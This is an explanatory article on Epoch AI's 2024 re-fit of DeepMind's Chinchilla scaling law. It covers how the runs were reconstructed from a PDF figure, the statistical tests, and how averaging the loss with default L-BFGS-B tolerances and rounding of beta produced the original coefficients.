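# Epoch AI's re-fit of DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law

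## What did the Chinchilla paper estimate, and how?

In April 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, re-fitted DeepMind's formula for predicting a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published numbers in the formula were wrong because the software that searched for the best ones had stopped too early. They also found that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. Other researchers had already used the published numbers in theories of scaling, cost calculations and forecasts of advanced AI.

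The Chinchilla scaling law first appeared in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model that DeepMind trained to test its conclusions. Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

### Loss, compute and the trade-off

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 (in natural logarithms) means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

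The loss falls mainly through increases in N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of training tokens. Raising either one requires more computation, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is C ≈ 6ND.

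A developer usually knows its compute budget C in advance, from the number of chips and the weeks available, and can train the largest model only once. With C fixed, doubling the model's size N halves the number of training tokens D. The loss is lowest at a pair of N and D somewhere between a huge model trained on few tokens and a tiny model trained on many, and researchers call that pair compute-optimal.

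In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. They estimated that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

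### Two ways of finding the minimum

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They trained each size for several lengths of time. Training normally begins with large adjustments to the parameters, and the adjustments shrink along a planned schedule. Halfway through a long schedule, they are still large, and the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, and the DeepMind team argued that measuring loss partway through those runs made short training look worse than it is.

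Approach 1 uses whole training curves. The team took model sizes from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They smoothed and interpolated each run's loss curve to get a loss for every amount of compute up to the end of the run. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. They then fitted a power law relating optimal model size to compute, N_opt ∝ C^a, and got a = 0.50, which implies that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

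In Approach 2, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allowed, and used only the final losses. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve, because loss is higher both for models too small for the budget and for models trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine minima, which gave a = 0.49.

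### The parametric law

Approach 3 starts from an equation for the loss itself. The team pooled the final losses from the runs of the other two approaches and fitted this formula, the parametric law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It has five parameters of its own, which are easy to confuse with the parameters of the language model:

- E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of parameters or data can remove. In theory it equals the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor.
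- A sets the size of the penalty for having a finite model.
- α sets how quickly that penalty shrinks as the model grows.
- B sets the size of the penalty for training on finite data.
- β sets how quickly that penalty shrinks as the data grows.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the parameter term by 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18 percent. Together, the two terms make up the reducible loss. Splitting the loss into three parts follows a standard decomposition in learning theory, but the exponents came from the fit. They are well below the values around one half that results for simpler settings pointed to.

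To find the five values, Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss for each run, and minimised the Huber loss of the difference. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) defines the Huber loss of a difference z as z²/2 when |z| is no more than a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond it. Small errors count quadratically and large ones only linearly, which limits how much a few odd runs can affect the fit. The team set δ to just 0.001, so any run whose loss the formula misses by more than about 0.1 percent falls in the linear part.

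Problems like this have no algebraic solution, so the team used L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that starts from a guess and reduces the fitting error in small steps until the improvement becomes too small. Such a search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so they ran it from a grid of starting points (4,500 combinations, going by the ranges they list) and kept the best result.

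### Deriving the optimum

Once the law is in hand, the best allocation follows from calculus. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, so that the loss depends on N alone, and set the derivative to zero. The condition that comes out is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If a developer makes the model 1 percent larger, the parameter term shrinks by about α percent. Because the compute budget is fixed, the model must train on 1 percent fewer tokens, so the data term grows by about β percent. The equation means that, at the optimum, the decrease in the parameter term equals the increase in the data term.

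Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N_opt = G (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Note that the exponent for model size has the *data* exponent on top. If extra data reduces the data term quickly (a large β), a modest increase in tokens is enough and the rest of a growing budget can go to parameters. If β is small, the budget has to go to data. A and B affect where the line of optimal models lies but not its slope, so an error in β passes straight into the advice about how to scale. From this approach the DeepMind team reported a = 0.46.

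### The Chinchilla model and the 20-token rule

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the three approaches put the best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of that range for data and computational efficiency, and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0.

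With the published values, the parametric law also predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla (about 1.94) than for Gopher (about 1.99). Chinchilla's smaller size raises the parameter term by 0.03, but its larger training set lowers the data term by 0.09. The test showed that a much smaller model trained on much more data beats Gopher, as all three approaches had predicted, but it could not show whether 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 40 billion, which is where the approaches differed.

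Dividing 1.4 trillion tokens by 70 billion parameters gives the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) calls it the influential "20-to-1" heuristic. The Chinchilla paper's projections from Approach 1 stay close to this ratio, with 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. But the ratio is the same at all sizes only if a is one half. D/N grows as C^(1−2a), so at a = 0.46 it would rise by about 20 percent with every tenfold increase in compute.

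These estimates were all far from Kaplan's 0.73, and the schedules turned out to be a poor explanation for the gap. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, and had worked with small models, in which embeddings are a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law at Kaplan's model sizes and with Kaplan's way of counting, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters, but 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

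### Why the parametric law travelled furthest

Approaches 1 and 2 estimate only the model size N and number of training tokens D that minimize loss for a given compute budget. Many questions require the loss at other values of N and D, which the parametric law can predict.

Serving a model to users is the clearest case. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so training one for longer than is compute-optimal can reduce the total compute for training and use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used the law with its published coefficients to find the N and D that reach a chosen loss with the lowest total. The parabola method could not have done this. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters and expects it to handle 10 trillion tokens from users. The developer would save 28 percent of total compute by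 training a model of 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times the data.

Others changed the formula itself. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it to cases where text is scarce and a model must train on it repeatedly, though they fitted new coefficients for their own dataset. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, by Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists about a dozen further extensions, with terms for factors such as numerical precision, pruning and data quality. Epoch AI had a practical reason to care whether the numbers were right, because its own forecasting method, the "Direct Approach", uses E. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* describes the method, which identifies human-level performance with a loss slightly above E. *Now this is forecasting*, an outside commentary, calls the Chinchilla law an important quantitative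 input to the method.

Czech and colleagues judge that Approach 2 has arguably been the most widely adopted, with Meta and DeepSeek among its users, because parabolas are easy to fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei call Approach 3 the standard way to fit a scaling law and its formula arguably the most popular one. Both can be right, because a laboratory that wants only the exponents for its own models can stop at parabolas, while anyone who needs a predicted loss has to use a formula. For years the most readily available formula was DeepMind's, which came with its coefficients filled in.

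### What a reader could already see in 2022

The Chinchilla paper already showed the disagreement between the approaches. Its table of exponents gives an interval for each exponent, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The team estimated these intervals by bootstrapping: they re-fit the data 100 times, each time using a random 80 percent of it.

| Approach | Exponent a | Reported interval | Best model at Gopher's budget |
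|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 67 billion parameters |
| 2. Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 63 billion parameters |
| 3. Parametric law | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 40 billion parameters |

Hoffmann and colleagues described the three results as comparable, and they are close together relative to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73. They did note that Approach 3 predicts smaller optimal models at large budgets. They explained that the law fitted the low-compute runs less well, so the Huber loss treated those runs as outliers and the fit gave more weight to the high-compute runs. Because the best model size seemed to grow slightly more slowly at high compute, this weighting would lead the fit to predict smaller models. The explanation was reasonable, and it made the gap between Approach 3 and the other two look like a property of the data.

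Yet the gap was large enough that, by Approach 3, Chinchilla itself was too large and had been trained on too little text. With the published values and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the left side of the condition for the optimum is 0.028 and the right side is 0.046, when they should be equal. An appendix table shows the same conflict. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the optimal amount of training data is 4.1 trillion tokens under Approach 3 but 1.5 trillion under Approach 1.

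The interval for Approach 3, 0.454 to 0.455, overlaps with neither of the others and is about 70 times narrower than the one for Approach 2. Approach 3 fits one formula to all the runs, so its estimate should be tighter than one from Approach 2's nine parabolas, but not by that much with only about 400 runs. The reported value of 0.46 also falls just outside the interval. Rounding may explain that, but the paper gives α and β to only two decimals, which alone leaves the exponent *a* uncertain by about 0.008 in either direction, several times the width of the interval.

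## How did Epoch AI rebuild the data, and what did its fit show?

To check Approach 3, Besiroglu and colleagues needed the model size, token count and final loss of each training run. They worked these out from the Chinchilla paper's Figure 4, a scatter plot with one dot per run. A dot's horizontal position gives the run's training compute, its vertical position the model's size, and its colour the final loss. The plot doesn't show the number of tokens, D, but it can be calculated from the compute, C, and the model size, N, using D = C/(6N).

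### Reading runs off a figure

This was possible because the paper's PDF stores the plot as drawing instructions, not pixels. The Epoch AI team converted the file to SVG, a text format for such drawings, and wrote a program to read each dot's coordinates and fill colour. They used the axis labels to convert the coordinates into FLOP and parameters, and the colour bar beside the plot to convert the colours into losses. The bar runs from 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale and has only 256 colours, so each colour stands for a narrow band of losses. Czech and colleagues later used the same technique on a figure in Meta's Llama 3 report.

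One step on the colour bar corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.36 percent. The team estimated the resulting imprecision at about 0.01, rising to 0.015 at a loss of 5. The model-size axis was another source of uncertainty. It has no tick marks, so the team assumed that the vertical centre of each printed label lines up with the value it shows.

They recovered 245 runs this way, out of the more than 400 that DeepMind reported, and left five out of their main fit. These five used about 10^19 FLOP, a level at which some of the larger models had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which at 10^19 FLOP means more than 2 billion parameters trained on fewer than about 0.8 billion tokens. The team could not tell why the losses were so high, and found the points hard to fit with the formula.

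The formula itself may partly explain the five high losses. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) fitted the parametric law to two other collections of training runs. The law fit well in the middle of the range, but its errors grew to several percent where models were very large or very small for the amount of data. The law adds a parameter term to a data term, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In these runs, extra data helped large models more. *Skaling* did not test DeepMind's runs, though, so the five losses remain unexplained.

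### The fit

Besiroglu and colleagues followed DeepMind's recipe as closely as they could. They looked for the values of E, A, B, α and β that minimise

Σ Huber_δ( LSE(log A − α log N, log B − β log D, log E) − log L )

where the sum runs over the 240 runs and δ = 0.001. LSE, or log-sum-exp, takes the exponential of each of its three entries, adds them up and takes the logarithm of the total. The result is just the logarithm of the loss that the law predicts. Czech and colleagues explain the point of this detour: searching over log A, log B and log E keeps A, B and E positive without extra constraints, and working with logarithms avoids numerical trouble when the terms span many orders of magnitude.

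The small δ is useful for data taken from colours. Rounding a loss to the nearest colour can shift it by up to 0.18 percent, enough to put many runs in the linear part of the Huber loss, where a few bad readings have limited influence on the fit.

The team started its search from DeepMind's grid of 4,500 starting points. Such a search can still miss the best solution. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran a similar procedure, with 3,125 starting points, on four datasets, one of which consisted of 123 of the runs Epoch AI had extracted. They also computed the lowest possible fitting error for each dataset, and the grid search's errors were 2 to 180 percent above it.

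The table compares DeepMind's values with Epoch AI's main fit and with a second fit that includes the five odd runs. The standard errors, in brackets, measure how much each estimate would typically vary from one sample of runs to another.

| | DeepMind | Epoch AI, 240 runs | Epoch AI, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
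| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.512 (0.018) | 0.567 (0.032) |

DeepMind's E, α and β have more decimals here than in the published text because they come from the paper's source file.

In the main fit, only two of the five numbers differ significantly from DeepMind's: the irreducible loss E and the data exponent β, which are each higher by about four standard errors. A and α differ by less than one standard error. B is five times as large as DeepMind's, but that difference is only 1.3 standard errors because B is hard to estimate precisely. It is the value the data term would have for a model trained on a single token, and the runs used hundreds of millions of tokens or more. The fit therefore has to extrapolate very far, and a small change in β changes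 B greatly.

The changes in E, B and β partly cancel out. Epoch AI's values give a higher minimum loss than DeepMind's, but the loss approaches it faster as data increases, so the two fits are similar over a limited range of data. At 10 billion tokens, E plus the data term is about 2.28 with either set of values. At a trillion tokens, it is 1.85 with DeepMind's values and 1.90 with Epoch AI's, and the gap grows to 0.12 with unlimited data.

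### Could the difference be chance?

Besiroglu and colleagues tested all five estimates at once, because the estimates are correlated and comparing them one at a time is not enough. A sample of runs that happens to push β up, for example, will usually push B up as well.

If DeepMind's numbers were the best fit to its full dataset, and Epoch AI's 240 runs were a random subset of that dataset, the gap d between the two sets of estimates would be due to chance. It would roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a covariance matrix Σ that records how much each estimate varies and how the estimates vary together. The quantity dᵀΣ⁻¹d, which measures the size of the gap relative to its expected spread, would then follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom and a mean of 5.

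The team estimated Σ with the bootstrap. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, with replacement, so some runs appeared several times and others not at all. They re-fitted the law to that sample, and repeated the process 4,000 times. The results showed how much the estimates vary from sample to sample.

The gap was far too large to be due to chance. The probability of one at least that big was below 10^−48, though the paper also gives a bound of 10^−51 for the same test. Neither exponent should be taken literally, because the normal approximation is unreliable so far from the centre. But the conclusion would hold under a much cruder test, since E and β each differ by four standard errors. The test is also conservative in one respect, because a subset shares its runs with the full dataset, so fits to the two should differ by less than Σ allows.

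When all 245 runs are included, even the five outliers, the joint test still rejects DeepMind's values (p = 6 × 10^−50), and E and β still differ significantly from DeepMind's. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold either way, though the estimates are more uncertain with the outliers included. The rejection does hold, but the replacement estimates are less secure, because including the five runs moves β from 0.37 to 0.45, a shift of about four times the standard error of the main fit.

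The allocation exponent a also changes, although the appendix table for the 245 runs lists it as 0.512, the same as in the main fit. The α and β in that table give 0.567. With the listed standard error of 0.032, an 80 percent interval around 0.567 would run from about 0.53 to 0.61. That barely overlaps with DeepMind's interval for Approach 2 and doesn't overlap with the one for Approach 1. The main fit's interval, about 0.49 to 0.54, overlaps with both. So the agreement between Epoch AI's fit and DeepMind's first two approaches, which the team counts in favour of its estimates, depends a good deal on leaving those five runs out.

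### The argument from 600,000 runs

Besiroglu and colleagues also worked out how much data it would take to get an interval for *a* as narrow as DeepMind's, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455.

Epoch AI's standard error for a is 0.018. An 80 percent interval, the kind DeepMind reported, extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so Epoch AI's is about 0.05 wide. DeepMind's is 0.001 wide, about 50 times narrower. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, an interval that narrow would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is about 600,000 instead of 240.

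The paper prints this product as 240 × 2116, which is actually about 508,000. The 2116 is 46 squared, and the interval is 0.046 wide before rounding to 0.05, so Epoch AI seems to have mixed the rounded and unrounded versions of the calculation. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because either figure is more than a thousand times the number of models DeepMind trained.

Sample size and resampling method can explain part of the gap. DeepMind had more runs, and using 400 instead of 240 would narrow the interval to about 0.036. DeepMind also computed its intervals from random 80 percent samples of the data. If it drew those samples without replacement, they would overlap so much that the spread of their estimates would be only about half the true uncertainty. Together, these two effects would reduce the expected width to 0.018, still 18 times the published width.

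In the first version of their paper, Besiroglu and colleagues also considered whether the DeepMind team had fitted losses recorded during training as well as the final ones, which could have given it hundreds of thousands of data points. They thought this unlikely, because it would contradict the Chinchilla paper's description of Approach 3 and its argument against using losses from partway through a schedule. Losses from the same run are also closely related, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand separate runs. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a proper calculation allowing for this would probably have narrowed the intervals less than tenfold.

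Epoch AI's wider interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because it measures how the fit varies between samples of runs but takes only one best fit from each sample. Mlodozeniec and Frei found other values of the five numbers that match the same data at least as well as the fit from a standard grid search. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on which of the four datasets was used.

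### Does the reconstruction hold up?

The chi-squared test only rules out chance. If Epoch AI had consistently misread the figure, every bootstrap sample would contain the same mistake. The team also acknowledged in the first version of its paper that DeepMind might have plotted its data incorrectly, in which case even a perfect reading of the figure would give the wrong data for the runs.

Errors in reading the colours are unlikely to explain the difference between the two fits. Misreading every loss by the same small amount would shift E by about that amount and leave the rest of the fit almost unchanged, but E differs by 0.12, roughly twelve times the estimated imprecision of the colour scale.

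The model-size axis was more open to challenge, and the blogger behind *Shape of Code* challenged it within two weeks. *A replication using the pdf* (2024) extracted the dots again from the drawing instructions in the PDF itself. The compute values agreed with Epoch AI's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 percent. The axis has no tick marks, so the blogger set the scale using the top edge of the plot, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line level with the label for 40 billion. On that scale, Epoch AI's positions for the lower labels were slightly off.

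The blogger re-fitted the law with the new sizes, and very little changed. E, α and β stayed at 1.82, 0.35 and 0.37, while A rose from 514.0, its value in the first version of Epoch AI's equation, to 548.5. A separate bootstrap estimate also gave 0.37 for β. Its values of 1.80 for E and 0.33 for α were each within one standard error of Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI had probably been right about the axis. Besiroglu wrote to the blogger that the dashed line seemed to stand for 39.5 or 39.6 billion parameters rather than 40 billion, and the right-hand panel of the same figure confirmed this with a value of 39.554 billion. On a logarithmic axis, a 1 percent error at the reference line stretches the whole scale and grows to about 9 percent at 100 million parameters. With the line at 39.554 billion, Epoch AI's positions for 100 billion, 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million parameters are exactly where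 they should be on a logarithmic axis. The "corrected" fit in the post is therefore best read as a sensitivity check that shows how little the result would change if the sizes had been wrong by that much.

It is not entirely clear from the Chinchilla paper how many parameters its models had. An appendix lists 50 models with their parameter counts and layer dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, none of the 50 matched the list. The listed counts were higher by 7.4 percent on average and by 15.2 percent at most. One model is listed with 1.266 billion parameters, but its dimensions imply 1.073 billion. Changing one multiplier in the formula from four to five reproduced 44 of the 50 listed counts. That left three candidate versions of the parameter count, N, which were the listed one, the one from the standard formula and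 the one from the modified formula.

They ran Epoch AI's fitting code on each version. None of the five estimates changed significantly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the listed counts and about 0.6 with the standard formula. If anything, the 20-to-1 rule looked steadier with the formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts to test how much error would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A but not the exponents. The trend in the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays flat, but its level shifts. If every count were 10 percent too high, a true ratio of 20 would appear as about 18. Random errors mostly widen the uncertainty, although large ones also raise the estimated ratio.

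Errors that affect small and large models differently distort the fit more. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, as might happen if one team counts embeddings and another does not, barely changes a large model's count but can nearly double a small one's. This changes the fitted α, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 when the researchers added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, about the size of the smallest model. Instead of staying constant, the best ratio then rises with compute if the counts are too high and falls if they are too low.

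Stretching or squeezing the range of model sizes has a similar effect. Replacing N with a quantity proportional to N^s changes the fitted exponent from α to α/s, and the ratio again varies with compute. The dispute over the axis in Figure 4 was about an error of this kind, with s at about 0.99. That would change α by only about 1 percent, which is much less than its standard error of nearly 6 percent.

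## Why was the original fit wrong, and how did DeepMind's authors respond?

On 17 April 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, the Epoch AI paper's first author, announced the preprint online. He said the team had asked the DeepMind authors for help but received no reply. At that point Epoch AI could show that the published numbers were wrong but could only guess at the reason, and it used the preprint to ask the DeepMind authors to clarify.

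Sebastian Borgeaud, one of four researchers listed as equal contributors to the Chinchilla paper, then explained the error in a public Twitter thread. The DeepMind team had averaged the Huber losses over the training runs instead of summing them, and had left the optimizer, L-BFGS-B, on its default tolerances. Averaging scaled down the objective, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best values. When Epoch AI deliberately repeated the mistake on its reconstructed runs, it got DeepMind's numbers. Besiroglu thanked the authors and called the error understandable. In May, he and his colleagues added the explanation to their paper.

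### How an average stopped the search

Averaging is harmless in theory. Dividing the total error by the number of runs shrinks every value of the objective by the same factor, so the same five numbers minimise both versions. It causes trouble because optimizers decide when to stop by comparing the objective with fixed thresholds.

At every step, L-BFGS-B works out how steeply the error changes with each of the five numbers, estimates the curvature from its most recent steps, and moves to a new point. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, gives two conditions under which it stops. One concerns the improvement from a single step, where f is the objective:

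(f_k − f_{k+1}) / max(|f_k|, |f_{k+1}|, 1) ≤ 2.2 × 10^−9

The other is that none of the slopes is steeper than 10^−5.

When the objective is above 1, the rule divides the improvement by the size of the objective, so rescaling makes no difference. Below 1, the denominator stays at 1, so the rule compares the improvement itself with a fixed threshold. The slope rule uses a fixed threshold whatever the size of the objective.

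DeepMind's objective was far below 1. With δ = 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 1 percent adds only about 0.00001 to the total, and averaging over hundreds of runs shrinks that contribution by a further factor of several hundred. Epoch AI's 240 runs give a sense of the sizes involved. DeepMind's unrounded values miss the observed losses by about 0.56 percent on average and Epoch AI's by about 0.47 percent (both figures follow from the log-likelihoods discussed below), which leads to these rough values:

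| | Averaged | Summed | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective at Epoch AI's solution | 4 × 10^−6 | 0.001 | none |
| Improvement available from DeepMind's solution | 9 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−4 | 2.2 × 10^−9 per step |
| Average slope between the two solutions | 5.5 × 10^−7 | 1.3 × 10^−4 | 10^−5 |

The optimizer adjusts log A, log B, log E, α and β. Measured in these parameters, the two solutions are about 1.6 units apart, with nearly all of the distance in log B. Dividing the available improvement in the objective by this distance gives an average slope 18 times smaller than SciPy's threshold if the errors are averaged, and 13 times larger than the threshold if they are summed. This shows how a search could stop at DeepMind's values when the errors are averaged but continue when they are summed. It isn't a reconstruction of DeepMind's run, because SciPy checks the steepest of the five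 parameters' slopes, not the average slope along one line.

The shape of the error surface made this worse. Raising B, β and E together barely changes the predictions within the range of the data, so the surface is like a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. An optimizer descends the sides quickly, then has to travel far along the floor for a small gain. If it stops there, the fit looks reasonable, but B, β and E can all be far from their best values.

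DeepMind's grid of starting points gave little protection against stopping early, because every search used the same stopping rules and the team then chose the best result. The published values may even reflect a starting point. A and B are 406.4 and 410.7, so their logarithms are 6.01 and 6.02, although the formula doesn't require them to be close. The grid used the same starting values for both logarithms, including 5. A search that started both at 5 and stopped early could have left them nearly equal, though this could also be a coincidence. In Epoch AI's fit, the logarithms are 6.2 and 7.6.

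Several simple changes would have avoided the problem: summing the errors, setting tighter tolerances, or multiplying the objective by a large constant.

### Why the intervals came out so narrow

A bootstrap measures uncertainty only if each re-fit reaches the minimum for its own sample of runs. Leaving out a different fifth of the runs each time moves that minimum, and it moves furthest along the valley floor, where the data constrain the parameters least. An optimizer that treats the floor as flat doesn't reach the new minimum. It may adjust a little in the steep directions, but it stops close to where it would have stopped with any other sample.

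The hundred re-fits therefore gave nearly identical estimates, which made DeepMind's interval about 50 times narrower than Epoch AI's. The spread mostly reflected how little the optimizer had moved, so adding more resamples would not have helped.

Epoch AI switched to BFGS for its own bootstrap. This related optimizer builds up a full estimate of the curvature instead of relying on a few recent steps, and the team found that it got very close to the minimum without a grid of starting points. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also used BFGS, with several random starts, and re-fitted each of 200 resamples from scratch. They fitted the parametric law to the Chinchilla runs, holding back roughly the tenth that used the most compute. The typical error in predicting those held-back runs was 2.3 percent (95 percent interval 1.6 to 2.7 percent).

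Epoch AI reproduced the original numbers by repeating DeepMind's mistake of stopping the search early, which is strong evidence that Borgeaud's diagnosis was right. It is weaker evidence that the reconstructed runs match the originals, since a search that stops early would give similar numbers on somewhat different data. Epoch AI said at the time that it wasn't sure the two datasets matched exactly.

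### The error that came from rounding

Rounding in the printed formula caused another error, unrelated to the optimizer. The Chinchilla paper gives β as 0.28, while its source file has 0.2849. The rounding is correct, but β is an exponent on D, the number of training tokens, which is very large. Using 0.28 multiplies the data term by D^0.0049, which makes it 13 percent too high at 10^11 tokens.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the printed values predict a loss of 2.69 and the unrounded ones 2.63. The difference of 0.06 is several times the imprecision Epoch AI had estimated for its reading of the colours. DeepMind seems to have used the unrounded values in its own calculations, since they give the paper's figure of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, while the printed ones give about 32 billion.

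In the first version of its paper, Epoch AI tested the rounded values printed in DeepMind's paper, so it attributed errors caused by rounding to the fit itself. It reported that DeepMind's formula predicted losses that were too high by 0.05 on average, and that 98 percent of the runs had a smaller fitting error under Epoch AI's formula than the median run had under DeepMind's. Both comparisons were accurate for the formula as printed, but they overstated how badly the optimizer had done.

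The revised paper separates the two problems with a likelihood comparison. Besiroglu and colleagues turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the errors, with a scale that they fitted separately for each set of values, and calculated how probable the 240 observed losses were under each. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit. Because δ is so small, the distribution is almost exactly a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Its best log-likelihood depends only on the number of runs n and the average size m of the error in the logarithm of the loss:

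log-likelihood = −n (1 + ln 2m)

Solving for m turns the results into average errors:

| Values used | Log-likelihood | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 562 | 1.8% |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 838 | 0.56% |
| Epoch AI | 880 | 0.47% |

Rounding accounts for 276 of the 318 points between the top and bottom rows, or about 87 percent. The 42 points that remain after the rounding is undone are still far too many to attribute to chance. If DeepMind's values were the true ones, twice this remaining difference should follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom in a likelihood ratio test. The probability of a value of 84 or more would then be roughly 10^−16.

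Early stopping reduced accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point within the range of the data. This helps explain why the error went unnoticed for two years, since a plot of the unrounded formula against the runs would have looked fine. The error distorted the individual numbers in the formula and its predictions for much larger training runs.

According to the revised paper, reporting exponents to a few significant figures isn't precise enough when N and D are this large. Rounding β to two decimals can change the data term by up to about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens. The limit is 1.3 percent with three decimals and about 0.1 percent with four.

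### Corrections and missing data

The DeepMind authors said they planned to update their results and release the data, but they seem to have done neither. The available version of the Chinchilla paper is still the one from 29 March 2022, with the old coefficients and intervals. As of June 2026, the summary that Besiroglu and colleagues posted on Epoch AI's website gave the corrected formula and linked to the reconstructed runs, but did not mention the optimizer or the rounding.

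The original table of runs would show whether the five odd runs that Epoch AI left out really had such high losses. It would also supply the 150 or more runs missing from the reconstruction, and it would have settled the dispute over how Besiroglu and colleagues read the model-size axis.

Researchers have continued to use the reconstructed data. Mlodozeniec and Frei, for example, took their Chinchilla runs from a public collection in which Czech and colleagues had put Epoch AI's data into a standard format. They note that researchers sometimes have to read points off published figures because the underlying logs aren't available as numbers.

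### The same settings in later work

The combination that led to the DeepMind team's wrong fit is still in use. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote the standard objective as an average over runs and minimised it with SciPy's L-BFGS-B on its default settings, which they describe as common practice. Frei works at Google DeepMind, and Mlodozeniec did the research there as a student.

Their grid searches ended 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible fitting error, so DeepMind's 2022 result was not unusually bad by comparison. Its unrounded values have a fitting error about 20 percent higher than Epoch AI's solution on Epoch AI's 240 runs.

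An ordinary optimizer evaluates the error only at the points it visits, so it can't show how far its result is from the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, which divides the possible values of the five numbers into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the error in each box. If that bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats. It stops when the error of the best fit is within a chosen distance of the lowest remaining bound, which guarantees that it is also within that distance of the minimum.

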